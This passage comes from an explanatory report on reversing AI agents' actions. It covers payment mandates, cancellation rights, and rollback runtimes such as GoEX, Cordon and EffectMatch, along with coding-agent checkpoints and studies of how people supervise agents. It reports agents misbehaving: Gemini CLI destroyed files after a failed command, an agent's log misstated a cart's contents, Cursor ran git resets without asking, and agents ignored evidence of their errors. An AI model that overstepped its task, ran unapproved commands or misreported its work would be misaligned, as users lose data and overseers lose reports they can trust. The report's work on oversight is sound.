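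Otherwise she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which can help a buyer if the seller had reason to recognise the mistake. An order for 101 two-packs of dog food from a household that normally buys two boxes might qualify, but an order for one pair of expensive shoes looks like any other sale. She might try to recover the money from the company that made the agent, but Proskauer found that companies offering early agent products disclaimed responsibility in their terms for what the products did and asked users to cover claims arising from their use.

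### What payment protocols record

Companies have started to build systems for recording what a user allowed her agent to buy. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses records called mandates, which are digitally signed so that later changes to them can be detected. In the original version, a user who is present reviews the contents and price of a basket and signs a cart mandate. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the issuing bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

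These records would change the argument over the £250 shoes. If the user signed an intent mandate with a £100 limit, she can show that the purchase exceeded her permission, and software that checks the limit should have rejected it. If she signed a cart mandate showing £250, she has almost no case. If she signed an intent mandate that described the shoes but set no price, the record supports the shop.

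AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but does not create a new right to reverse a payment. The networks, banks and courts still decide who bears the loss under their own rules. Better evidence can work against the user, because a bank that might once have given her the benefit of the doubt can now see her signature approving the basket.

A signature also shows only that she approved the purchase, not that she read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes five levels of autonomy for agents at financial institutions and addresses this problem at the middle level. There, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. Under the proposal, an institution would not qualify for that level if its approval logs showed people accepting requests by reflex. At the highest level, nobody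 approves actions at the time, but software blocks anything outside set limits and a person is told about the rest afterwards.

Other payment protocols differ in how buyers can get their money back. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, lets an agent pay with a token that works at only one shop and up to a set amount. The shop remains responsible for returns and refunds, as with any other order. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, software typically pays for a web service in dollar-linked tokens. Those transfers have no chargeback, so any refund depends on the seller. That may be acceptable for payments of a fraction of a cent, where a dispute would cost far more than the loss, but it makes x402 a poor choice for larger purchases, such as £250 shoes.

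### Do easy returns make buyers careless?

A right to cancel could make people choose less carefully, since they can reverse their mistakes. If mistakes became common enough, undo would lose its advantage in the earlier cost comparison. There is a lot of evidence on generous return policies in shopping, but it mostly measures how much people buy and return rather than how carefully they choose.

*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Refunding more of the price and making returns easier increased purchases. Accepting a wider range of items, such as sale goods, increased returns. Longer deadlines were associated with fewer returns.

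Buyers may purchase more without having become careless. Someone who cannot try on shoes before buying them online has good reason to order only if she can return them. If most of the extra purchases were careless, one would expect returns to rise strongly too. The meta-analysis cannot show whether buyers became careless, because careful buyers may return shoes that do not fit and careless buyers may keep poor purchases. Laboratory puzzles measure care more directly, by recording how long people plan before they act.

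One explanation for the finding on deadlines is that people with plenty of time put off the return until they have grown used to the item or forgotten about it. If so, extending an undo window from two weeks to three months could leave more mistakes uncorrected. An agent's user may be especially likely to delay, because she did not choose the item and may not know that the return period has started.

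How often people use their right to cancel varies widely. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed US businesses that had to tell customers about a short period for cancelling a contract. The businesses reported that customers rarely used it. The National Retail Federation, a US trade association, estimated in 2025 that shoppers would return about 19% of online purchases by value. A low rate could mean that customers are satisfied or that they don't know they can cancel. All this research covers people buying things for themselves, so none of it measures whether people give an agent vaguer instructions when they know they can return what it buys.

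### Waiting periods and limits on risk

Cancellation rights might affect the people who write the rules as well as buyers. A lawmaker or software designer who gives users time to reconsider could decide that strict limits are no longer necessary. Grossmann (2026) tested this in *Paternalism and Deliberation* with 2,702 people from a survey panel representative of the US population.

Each participant made a rule for someone else who was about to play a risky game. The player sees 25 boxes and decides how many to open. Every box contains $20, but one random box also wipes out all the winnings. A player who opens k boxes earns 20k(1 − k/25) dollars on average, which is $120 for ten boxes and nothing for all 25. The participant could cap the number of boxes the player opened or set no limit.

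Grossmann varied how much time the player had. Some rule-makers learned that the player would decide at once, and others that the player would wait a day before deciding. In the undo version, the player chose at once but could revise the choice a day later, before anyone opened the boxes. This version corresponds to holding. A final group of rule-makers could choose whether to impose the one-day wait.

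| Player's situation | Rule-makers | Average cap | Boxes they expected the average player to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | 639 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| Waits a day | 717 | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| Decides at once, can revise the next day | 656 | 17.3 | 10.9 |
| Rule-maker chooses whether to impose a wait | 690 | 17.7 | 11.6 |

The caps hardly differed. Grossmann could rule out, by the usual standard, even a small effect of waiting a day rather than deciding at once, and the data were about 12 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This is surprising because the rule-makers expected players who could wait or revise to open about one box fewer on average, so they did not think a chance to revise would make players reckless.

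In the group that could impose a wait, 38.7% did so, and they set about the same caps as those who did not, so the wait was used in addition to the cap instead of replacing it. In this group, 25.2% imposed both a wait and a cap, 13.5% only a wait, and 39.3% only a cap. Adding the option of a wait raised the share who restricted the player in any way from 67.9% to 78.0%.

Relaxing the cap could have been reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose half of an agent's wrong purchases stand because the user notices them too late. If each costs £250, the average loss per wrong purchase is £125, ignoring the cost of returns. A spending cap that reduces each purchase to £100 lowers the average loss to £50, saving £75. If better cancellation rights mean that only one wrong purchase in ten stands, the same cap saves just £15. The cap therefore saves less when the user is more likely to cancel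 in time, but it still blocks some expensive purchases that she wants.

Grossmann suggests that the rule-makers saw the two measures as protecting different people. A day's wait might help a player who is slightly too bold, while a cap restrains one who would open nearly every box. The evidence for this is tentative, partly because Grossmann asked only what the average player would do. The same reasoning would still apply to an agent's purchases. A buyer may notice and return the wrong shoes, and a cap stops the agent from spending £20,000 on something she cannot return.

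Restrictions were easy to add in the experiment because the rule-maker lost nothing by adding a second rule and the players' sessions took two days either way. Outside the experiment, a shop that imposes a wait loses sales, and a user who sets one has to wait herself. People who face these drawbacks might be more willing to give up one protection in exchange for the other.

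## GoEX and other systems that roll back an agent's actions

Cancelling a purchase depends on the shop, the bank and the law. Software can do more to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases or online accounts. Every tool call can pass through a runtime, a program that carries out the agent's actions and can save the data needed to undo them.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a runtime, *GoEX*, around this idea. At the time, a person supervising an agent usually read the language model's code or command and decided whether to run it. Code is hard to read, so they proposed running it first and letting the person judge the result. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, though they conceded that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

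The GoEX paper's main example is an assistant that should email the user's boss but sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. A runtime can't take that message back once someone has read it. GoEX therefore reverses actions where it can and limits the possible damage from the rest.

### Reversing web requests, files and databases

Many online services accept requests from other software, for example to post a message or add a calendar event. Few offer a general undo, so GoEX looks for a second request that offsets the first. It keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If an action is missing from the table, GoEX prompts the language model to write a reversal, then records whether it worked so that the model does not repeat a mistake. For more certainty, a developer can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

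A command that sounds like the opposite of an action doesn't always reverse it correctly. Deleting a Slack message is the opposite of sending it, but a request that deletes the last five messages may also remove four that the agent didn't write. Some reversals also need preparation. If an email service gives outside software no way to recover deleted mail, the runtime has to save a copy before the agent deletes anything.

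GoEX can undo changes to files with Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. Git cannot track anything outside that folder, so GoEX confines the agent to it. Alternatively, the language model writes a command that should reverse the original one. GoEX tests the pair by running both commands on an isolated copy of the folder and comparing the contents before and after. The model also writes this test. For some operations, the test may compare only the file names, in which case a pair of commands that emptied a file but kept its name would pass.

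Databases have had a more reliable method for decades. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Suppose an agent moves £50 from a holiday budget to a food budget by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. Without a transaction, if the program crashes between the two steps, £50 disappears from the records. With one, both changes are provisional until the program commits them, making them permanent. Before that, the program can discard both by rolling them back.

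GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user has reviewed and approved the result. This is a form of prior approval, but the user approves a finished result instead of a proposed command. While the transaction is open, other people may have to wait to change the same data.

GoEX's other method for databases commits the change at once and has the language model write a reversal. Nobody has to wait, but the reversal may fail. GoEX first tests the reversal on a small imitation database, which the model also generates because copying the real one would take a lot of resources. If the model is wrong about the database, the same mistake could therefore appear in the action, the reversal and the test.

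### Limiting damage that undo cannot repair

When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose restricting what the agent can access. A user might let it read her email but not send any. They treat the restriction as the user's statement of how much risk she accepts. She may tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to her bank account.

GoEX stores a user's passwords and access keys on the user's own device and releases only those that a task seems to need. It looks for the name of a service in the request, so "send a Slack message" releases the key for Slack but not the one for the user's bank. This test is crude. "Email Ana about the Slack outage" could release the Slack key unnecessarily, and "tell the team I'm running late" names no service. Developers can replace the test with a better one.

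Restricting an agent's access does not prevent mistakes in the actions it is still allowed to take. An agent that is allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person, and if the user withholds that permission, she has to send every email herself.

Patil and colleagues built GoEX and released its code, but they reported no measurements, such as how often the model's reversals worked or whether people find more errors by checking results than by checking code. It is plausible that results are easier to judge when the agent has misplaced a file, but less so when it has changed 4,000 rows of a database. Patil and colleagues also warned that feedback on an agent's work can arrive after other work has built on it.

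### Sagas

An open transaction suits work that takes seconds. Booking a trip takes longer and involves an airline, a hotel and a railway, none of which will lock its database while it waits for the others. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such long tasks in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted it for AI agents.

A saga divides a task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system carries out

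Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

starting with the most recent completed step and working back to the first. The failed step itself needs no compensation as long as it had no effect.

Rolling back a transaction discards provisional changes, while a saga has to offset final changes that other people may already have seen or acted on.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

Chang and Geng illustrate their design with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose an agent books part of such a trip in four steps, at the invented prices below, and finds at the third step that the train is sold out.

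| Step | Booking | Price | What happens | Compensation | Cancellation fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | $700 | Booked | Cancelled second | $150 |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | $480 | Booked | Cancelled first | $40 |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | $60 | Sold out | None needed | None |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | $240 | Never attempted | None needed | None |

The agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user paid $1,180 and gets back $990, losing $190 to fees. She may also wait days for the refunds, and the same flight may cost more if she books it again.

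Undoing bookings in reverse order matters when a later booking depends on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first might void the discount while the room was still booked.

Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response. If a bus to Cologne costs $80, taking it is much cheaper than losing $190 and starting again. The order of booking matters too. If the agent had tried the train first, it would have found the problem before spending anything. But a nonrefundable booking is safest after everything else has succeeded, so these two rules conflict if the train is both nonrefundable and likely to sell out.

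### Keeping the record outside the agent

To cancel a hotel booking, an agent must remember that it made the booking, along with the booking number and the cancellation deadline. Language models can lose such details during a long task, so SagaLLM stores them outside the model, with a record of which bookings depend on which. When a later step fails, SagaLLM compensates for the completed ones, for example by cancelling the hotel.

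Chang and Geng mostly tested whether systems could keep track of events. In March 2025 they compared SagaLLM with four language models on four planning problems. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 triples driving times to and from the airport. One model, DeepSeek R1, produced a new plan in which a driver called Pat set out for the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

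Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but the plan from OpenAI's o1 also got everyone to the wedding on time. The problems involved schedules but no real bookings, so they provide no evidence of how often an agent's cancellations succeed or how much they cost.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent destroyed data after losing track of events. A user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this state should attempt a repair, and recommends logs, backups and recovery controls that work without the agent.

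*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) also bases recovery on a log. Users can add the RAC software to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. The paper reports that, on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than methods that rely on a language model for recovery, both in time and in the amount of text the model had to process. Three of the four researchers work for WSO2, a software company, so independent tests would be useful.

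### Holding a whole task

A runtime can avoid leftover effects by stopping a wrong action before it affects anyone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, also called Cordon, that holds an agent's changes until it has checked the task as a whole. The agent works on a separate view of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

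Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single tool call shows. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs and the message from the summary, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

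Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing safeguards stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45 in advance. However, the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. An invitation sent to the wrong person would probably break none of these rules.

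Another test measured recovery from five scripted failures, each repeated three times. The work could continue in all 15 trials after Cordon rolled back the failed step, but in none after Git's restore command, partly because Git leaves new, untracked files in place. Adding a cleanup command raised Git's total to 12, and the remaining failures involved changed file permissions. GoEX uses Git, so its rollbacks may leave more files and changes behind than a user would expect.

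An approved action may also have effects that no one approved, a problem that *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Suppose a company lets an agent mark invoice 4711 as paid, but a database rule automatically creates a notification whenever an invoice changes. The paper's runtime, EffectMatch, makes the change in an open transaction, compares everything that changed with the approved result and finds the extra notification. It then rolls back both the invoice update and the notification.

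The tests covered 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. Each task was run three times without faults, three times with a change deliberately left out, and three times with a change deliberately repeated.

| | No safeguard | Cancel if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs accepted, out of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results accepted after a missing change, out of 618 | 354 | 138 | 0 |
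| Wrong results accepted after a repeated change, out of 618 | 138 | 138 | 0 |

EffectMatch got its perfect score without having to reject every faulty run, because some of those runs still ended with the right result. Cancelling a run whenever a tool reported an error worked poorly by comparison, since it missed many wrong results and rejected 21 correct runs in which the agent had recovered from an error.

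The approved results for these 206 tasks came from saved runs without faults, which EffectMatch would not have in ordinary use. For 12 tasks, Zhang and colleagues instead worked out the approved result beforehand from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch again accepted every correct run and rejected all 117 runs with wrong results.

Either way, somebody has to specify the result before the agent acts. This is practical for an invoice but not for a request to plan a weekend in Rome. EffectMatch reverses GoEX's division of labour, since a person or company policy sets the desired result in advance and the software checks what happened against it.

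Holding back all of a task's actions until the end is difficult when one step needs an answer from outside. For example, an agent cannot leave a flight booking in an outbox if it needs the confirmed arrival time to choose a hotel. Once the booking goes out, Cordon can only record what happened and support compensation. When an outside service offers no way to hold a change, EffectMatch checks whatever evidence it can get afterwards. If the result is wrong or uncertain, EffectMatch blocks the steps that depend on it but does not reverse the action.

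### Restoring files and databases together

In a single task, an agent often changes both files on the user's computer and data stored elsewhere. For example, it might correct customer records in an online database and write a local report of the corrections. If the user rolls back only the report, it no longer matches the database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that reverses both the local and the remote changes.

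Planarian saves checkpoints of the agent's files and running programs, and records which requests to outside services came before each checkpoint. To return to a checkpoint, it compensates for the later requests in reverse order and then restores the files and programs. It rejects any outside request it can't compensate for. This prevents unexpected gaps in the undo but also rules out useful irreversible actions.

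The prototype can compensate only for changes to databases that use SQL, the standard database language. Before changing or deleting a row, it saves the old values. After adding a row, it saves the row's identifier so that it can delete the row later. It saves this information in the same transaction as the agent's change, so the database cannot record the change without the information needed to reverse it.

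Guo and colleagues replayed recorded work on 50 database tasks, saving a checkpoint after every request. Planarian added 3% to the total time, partly because it could save most checkpoints while the language model was producing its next response. This delay looks manageable, but the test did not measure whether users notice a mistake in time or choose the right checkpoint.

An agent can also use checkpoints to try different approaches. In a version of Mario, an agent that could return to earlier checkpoints scored 15 times as much as an agent without checkpoints. Some of that gain had another cause, because an agent whose game was saved but who could not return to the saves also outscored the agent without checkpoints. Guo and colleagues note that saving can change the game's timing.

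| System | Files and data that it controls | Outside services | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | Restores files; holds or compensates database changes | Compensates | Working software, no measurements |
| SagaLLM | Saves the state of the plan | Compensates | Four planning problems without real bookings |
| Cordon | Holds | Holds until release | Stopped harm in 45 of 45 risky workflows |
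| EffectMatch | Holds | Holds where the service allows it | Accepted no wrong results on 206 business tasks |
| Planarian | Restores | Compensates for database changes | Added 3% to the time for 50 database tasks |

These systems are unusual in offering rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and called rollback the "rarest capability". Most of the work concerned storing and retrieving information. An agent that keeps information between tasks needs to correct its memory as well as its actions. If it cancels a trip but still remembers it as booked, it may later decline a meeting on those dates.

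### When a compensating step fails

An agent may be unable to fully undo a hotel booking because the website is down or the deadline for free cancellation has passed. The risk of an incomplete rollback grows with the number of steps. If each compensating step works 98% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step task can be fully rolled back about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so nearly one rollback in five would be incomplete.

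Suppose the hotel cancellation fails in the Berlin example. If the agent then cancels the flight, the user has a room in Berlin and no way to get there. If it stops, she has a flight and a room but no train, which may be easier to fix. The saga's order doesn't determine which outcome is better. The runtime can retry the cancellation, but it should also tell her which bookings remain, because "undo failed" could describe either situation.

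A compensating step can also succeed and still do harm. Suppose an agent enters the wrong address for a customer, and a colleague then corrects the phone number in the same database row. If the runtime restores the whole row, it erases the colleague's correction along with the wrong address. Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, which is often untrue of a shared database.

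### Work that depends on the mistake

Other people can act on a mistake before anyone reverses it. Suppose an agent lists a $200 jacket for $20, and three customers buy one before the shop restores the price half an hour later. The shop still has to honour the orders or cancel them and apologise. SagaLLM's record of dependencies can identify the agent's own later steps, but it may not include what customers did. EffectMatch avoids some of these problems by blocking dependent steps until it has confirmed the result, but this also delays correct work.

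Agents' errors can stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that gap leaves 67 steps in which other work can come to depend on the error. A language model classified the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

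In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error's effects. Better rollback would have helped only if something had prompted its use.

Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Planarian tries to prevent the agent from repeating the mistake by telling it, once restored, what it did after the checkpoint and what happened as a result. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar method that restores both the agent's context and its surroundings but keeps a memory of earlier attempts.

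### Repeating an outside action

Suppose an agent pays a supplier €500 and then damages a file. The user restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. If this also restores the agent's list of completed tasks, the list no longer includes the payment, so the agent pays again. Wang and colleagues note that current systems for restoring agents can repeat payments in this way.

Payment software commonly prevents duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier attached to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service does not pay again. Agents make this harder because the language model writes the request anew each time. The first version might name "Acme, invoice 12" and the next "Acme Ltd, inv. 0012". If the software derives the key from the wording, the keys differ and both payments go through. A safer runtime assigns the key to the step in the task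 and stores it where restoring the agent can't erase it.

A lost reply can cause the same problem without any rollback. The agent sends the payment, the connection drops and no confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, but giving up may leave the supplier unpaid. After a crash, Cordon resends a message or payment it had already released only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not go through. EffectMatch gives each approved action a single-use permission and marks the permission as used before sending the request. If the result remains unclear, EffectMatch stops the steps that depend on it, and any new attempt requires a new approval. Someone may then have to check with the bank or the supplier whether the €500 arrived.

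## Coding agents: from approving each step to restoring checkpoints

Most of these rollback systems are research prototypes, but several coding agents already include a simpler kind of rollback. A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. If it saves checkpoints, the programmer can let it work without approving each step and return to an earlier version if she dislikes the result.

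### What Claude Code saves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checkpoint captures the state of the code before the agent starts on that prompt. To go back, the user types `/rewind` and picks one of her earlier prompts from a list. She can then restore the files, the conversation or both.

If she restores only the files, the conversation still contains the failed attempt. That may help the agent avoid the same mistake, but the agent may also act as if its discarded changes still exist. If she restores both the files and the conversation, the agent has no record of the attempt and could repeat it. Claude Code puts the old prompt back in the input box, so she can reword it before trying again.

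Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has only about four prompts, so the limit of 100 rarely matters. The undo window is therefore about a month, and the user can lengthen it.

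A bigger limitation is that one checkpoint covers everything the agent does in response to a prompt. In the same study, each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If an agent makes ten edits and the seventh is wrong, rewinding also removes the nine good ones, so the user may find it easier to fix the mistake by hand. Sessions with apparent experts averaged 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, so experts lose more work when they rewind. They can reduce the loss by splitting a task into several prompts. For example, if one prompt reorganises a file and the next adds tests, the user can discard the tests and keep the reorganised file.

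Programmers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software can use the same mechanism. The main example in Anthropic's *File checkpointing* turns on checkpoints and lets the agent edit files without asking, so undo replaces prior approval. In another example, the program rewinds automatically when a check fails, so nobody has to notice the error.

### Changes that a checkpoint misses

Claude Code tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding does not reverse changes that the agent makes by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, has the same limitation. Its documentation, *Checkpointing (Beta)*, lists commands that delete, rename and copy files as examples of commands whose changes are not tracked.

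The one exception is a file the agent has already changed with an editing tool. Claude Code has a backup of that file and can restore it even if a shell command altered it later. One command could therefore damage two files when only one can be restored, and the user would have no obvious way to tell which.

Rewinding also does not reverse most edits by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. It usually ignores changes the user makes by hand. It skips linked files (entries in the project folder that point to files stored elsewhere) and shows a warning. Older versions of Claude Code followed these links during a rewind and could overwrite or delete the files they pointed to.

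A checkpoint contains copies of local files, so it cannot reverse changes to outside services either. Suppose the agent renames a column in a company's online database from "phone" to "mobile" and edits six files of code to match. If the user then rewinds, the program breaks because the six files refer to "phone" again while the database column is still named "mobile".

Work of this kind has become more common. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Writing and data analysis also grew. Checkpoints work well for written documents, so it is unclear whether checkpoints now cover more or less of the agent's work overall.

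### Cursor, Tabnine and IBM Bob

Cursor, a rival coding agent, has similar checkpoints. According to its documentation, they track the agent's changes but not the user's own edits, and Cursor stores them on the user's computer and deletes them automatically. Cursor creates a checkpoint at every prompt that leads the agent to change code, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*. Users are least likely to be watching agents that run in the background or on remote servers, but according to a reply in another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, the restore button does not appear for those agents.

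Tabnine takes a broader snapshot. According to its documentation, when its agent is about to run a tool call, it can save the state of all the project's files in a hidden Git repository. It also saves the conversation and the pending tool call, so after a restore it can propose the call again and the user can decide differently. Since the snapshot includes the whole project, restoring it should also bring back a project file that a shell command deleted.

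IBM's coding agent, Bob, also uses a hidden Git repository. Bob saves a snapshot when a task begins and before it changes files, but not automatically before it runs a command, according to IBM's documentation. If a programmer edits a file by hand for an hour and Bob then runs a command that deletes the file, the latest snapshot may not include those edits.

| | When it saves | What it saves | Important gap |
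|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | Files that the agent changes with its editing tools, and the conversation | Shell commands and most subagents' edits |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's changes | No restore button for background or cloud agents |
| Tabnine | Before a tool call | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Anything outside the project |
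| IBM Bob | At the start of a task and before file changes | The project's files | No automatic snapshot before commands |

Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to keep using Git for a permanent history. This matters because a coding tool can lose work for reasons unrelated to the agent's edits. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor replied that a bug in another part of the program appeared to have run Git commands without asking, and suggested using Git to recover the work.

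### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures on how closely people supervise a coding agent. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of Claude Code sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The study did not test whether checkpoints contributed to this rise.

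More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily watch most of them. But by early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in the previous autumn.

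Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues from this that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent.

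Some of the increase in automatic approval may simply have come from users learning how to change a setting they disliked, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Anthropic has since made its auto mode the default, so users in a repeat of the study would start with a different setting. Anthropic's June study covered sessions up to April but gave no new rate of automatic approval.

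### Four irreversible actions a day

For the February study, Anthropic also examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 500 tool calls a day would take about four irreversible actions daily. If 2% of them were wrong, as in the earlier cost comparison, the agent would make one irreversible mistake roughly every 12 or 13 days.

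A low rate also makes selective approval attractive. Yan measured eight seconds per prompt, so approving four actions a day takes about half a minute, provided the software can identify which actions need approval.

The 0.8% average covers agents with very different rates of irreversible actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and changes to code are usually easy to reverse. An agent that only edits files may go weeks without an irreversible action, while one that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply. Anthropic also sampled individual calls instead of whole tasks, so long coding jobs with hundreds of small edits count heavily in the average. The share of tasks that include at least one irreversible action is probably much higher. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including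 one.

Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the calls were probably security tests or simulations, which Claude could not reliably tell from real actions, so the figure may overstate the number of real irreversible actions.

Some of the other 99.2% of actions also can't be reversed with a product's undo function. If an agent deletes a file with a shell command, Claude Code's rewind will not restore it, though the user may be able to recover it from a backup. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular product's undo function will fail.

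### Checking a finished task

A checkpoint is useful only if a user notices that she needs it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) examined how well people find an agent's mistakes. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web for its user and lists its steps beside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

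In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One of the nine completed attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of the ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed but still got the wrong answer.

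Some participants relied on the agent's account of its work. In the one failed pizza order, which included garlic puffs and fries, the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, although the cart held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method had looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. One participant wrote that the agent had started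 logically and visited the right website.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
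|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that it came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new interface made participants faster at catching errors, but also more confident in their judgement when they missed one. With only 12 participants, even the result on confidence is uncertain.

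The checklist may have encouraged false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so participants saw a green tick next to any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met.

Missing 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46%, is close to the point at which undo loses its advantage in the earlier cost comparison. If 46% of wrong actions were not undone, undo would cost $1.99 per action and approval $2.10, assuming that checking costs ten cents per action. Participants needed nearly four minutes per task, which costs about $1.94 at $30 an hour, so that assumption holds only for tasks of around 20 actions. For a task of ten actions, undo would cost $2.08 per action, almost the same as approval.

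Everyday checking could be worse than this. The participants knew that their job was to look for errors, and several said they would make less effort in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake. Programmers, however, can run the code and test it, which the participants could not do. A failed test reveals a mistake without anyone reading the agent's log, but tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asked an agent to change one project and found that it had changed others too, which tests for the first project might not have caught.

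### How software practitioners supervise agents

The same study surveyed 115 software practitioners after interviewing 18. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could select more than one way they supervised agents.

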